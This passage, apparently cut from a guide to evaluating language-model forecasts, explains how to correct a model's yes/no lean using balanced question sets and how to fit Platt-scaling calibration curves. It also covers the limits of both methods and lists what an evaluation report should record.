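If the interface returns token probabilities, the evaluator can measure a lean on questions with known answers, half of them "yes" and half "no". The correction subtracts the average log-odds of "yes" on this balanced set:

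corrected log-odds = log-odds(*p*) − average log-odds on the balanced set

Suppose the average is −0.8, so the model leans towards "no". A raw probability of 0.40 has log-odds of −0.41. Subtracting −0.8 gives 0.39, which converts to a probability of 0.60 and changes the answer from "no" to "yes".

Bhatt and Ivanova call this method RBCorr and found that about 100 balanced questions were usually enough for a stable correction. The table shows its effect on Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training, using prompts with two examples:

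| Yes/no questions | Accuracy before post-training | With correction | Accuracy after post-training | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 74.2% | 86.6% | 78.8% | 84.6% |
| Reading comprehension | 59.0% | 87.9% | 86.6% | 88.7% |
| General knowledge | 79.0% | 87.0% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| Questions with context | 65.9% | 72.5% | 75.0% | 75.5% |

The correction helped most where the model had a strong lean. After post-training, the gains were small except in arithmetic. These figures measure accuracy, so they don't show that the corrected probabilities were calibrated.

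A correction rarely works outside the conditions in which the evaluator measured it. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the reduction in bias and the gain in accuracy. Only 10.4% of transfers to another model succeeded, along with 10.4% of transfers to another prompt and 21.9% of transfers to another set of questions. On average, corrections from another model or prompt did not improve accuracy and slightly increased the bias.

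Measuring the lean without asking a question is also unreliable. In their earlier study, Bhatt and Ivanova measured the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at the start of a text and used those as the correction. With one set of questions and a two-example prompt, this removed only 56% of the average lean. With another set, it overcorrected, and the models leaned about as strongly the other way. Corrections based on balanced questions removed nearly all of the lean in every case.

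The method assumes that a model without a lean would have average log-odds of zero on the balanced set. This assumption can fail if one kind of question is easier. For example, a model might have log-odds of +1 when "yes" is correct and −3 when "no" is correct, because false statements are easier for it to reject. The average is −1, so the correction would raise every probability even though all the original answers were right.

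Correcting forecasts using balanced questions can remove useful information. If only 20% of the events in a set usually happen, a model's lean towards "no" may partly reflect that rate. For forecasts, it is better to fit a calibration curve to past questions with their natural mix of outcomes.

### Fitting a calibration curve

A calibration curve converts a model's probabilities into ones that match past outcomes. A common version, called Platt scaling, has the same form as the first section's equation relating a stated probability to a forced choice:

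log-odds(corrected *p*) = *a* × log-odds(*p*) + *b*

Software finds the values of *a* and *b* that minimise the log loss, which is the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the forecast probability of the outcome that occurred. If *a* = 0.6 and *b* = −0.3, a forecast of 0.90 becomes 0.73, 0.50 becomes 0.43 and 0.10 becomes 0.17.

Different kinds of questions may need different corrections. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses the same *a* and *b* for questions from nine sources but adds an adjustment for each source. A penalty keeps these adjustments small unless the data clearly support larger ones.

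The evaluator should test the curve on questions not used to fit it. If a model forecasts the same event in March and April, both forecasts should go in the fitting set or both in the test set. In one of its tests, *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* left out one forecast at a time, but other forecasts about the same question could remain in the fitting set, and it warns that the results may therefore be too optimistic.

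Copying a slope from another forecaster is risky. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a forecasting system that averages several forecasts and applies a slope of √3 (about 1.73), which turns 0.80 into 0.92. The slope significantly improved the system's accuracy. When *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied the same slope to another set of averaged forecasts, the Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.152 to 0.154, and the squared error on negation pairs rose by 61%.

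A steeper slope can increase incoherence. In the rain example, a slope of √3 changes 0.62 to 0.70 and 0.24 to 0.12, so the sum falls from 0.86 to 0.82. A curve can also make a coherent pair incoherent if *b* is not zero. With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = −0.3, probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 become 0.55 and 0.31, which sum to 0.86. To avoid this, the evaluator can combine each negation pair into one probability, fit the curve to these combined values, and use one minus the result for the opposite event.

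A calibration curve also can't restore information that the format has removed. If a forced choice gives 0.99 for every event the model considers likely, no curve can separate the events with a 60% chance from those with a 90% chance, but asking the model for a number might.

### What to report

An implied probability is hard to interpret or reproduce without a record of how the evaluator obtained it. A report should include:

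- the exact prompt, including system instructions and any earlier messages
- the readout, temperature and reasoning setting
- the answer mass, if the readout uses token probabilities, and the number of unreadable replies
- the order of the answers and the meaning of each label
- the number of runs, and whether each used a new conversation
- the exact model version and the dates of the runs
- results in at least two formats, before and after any correction
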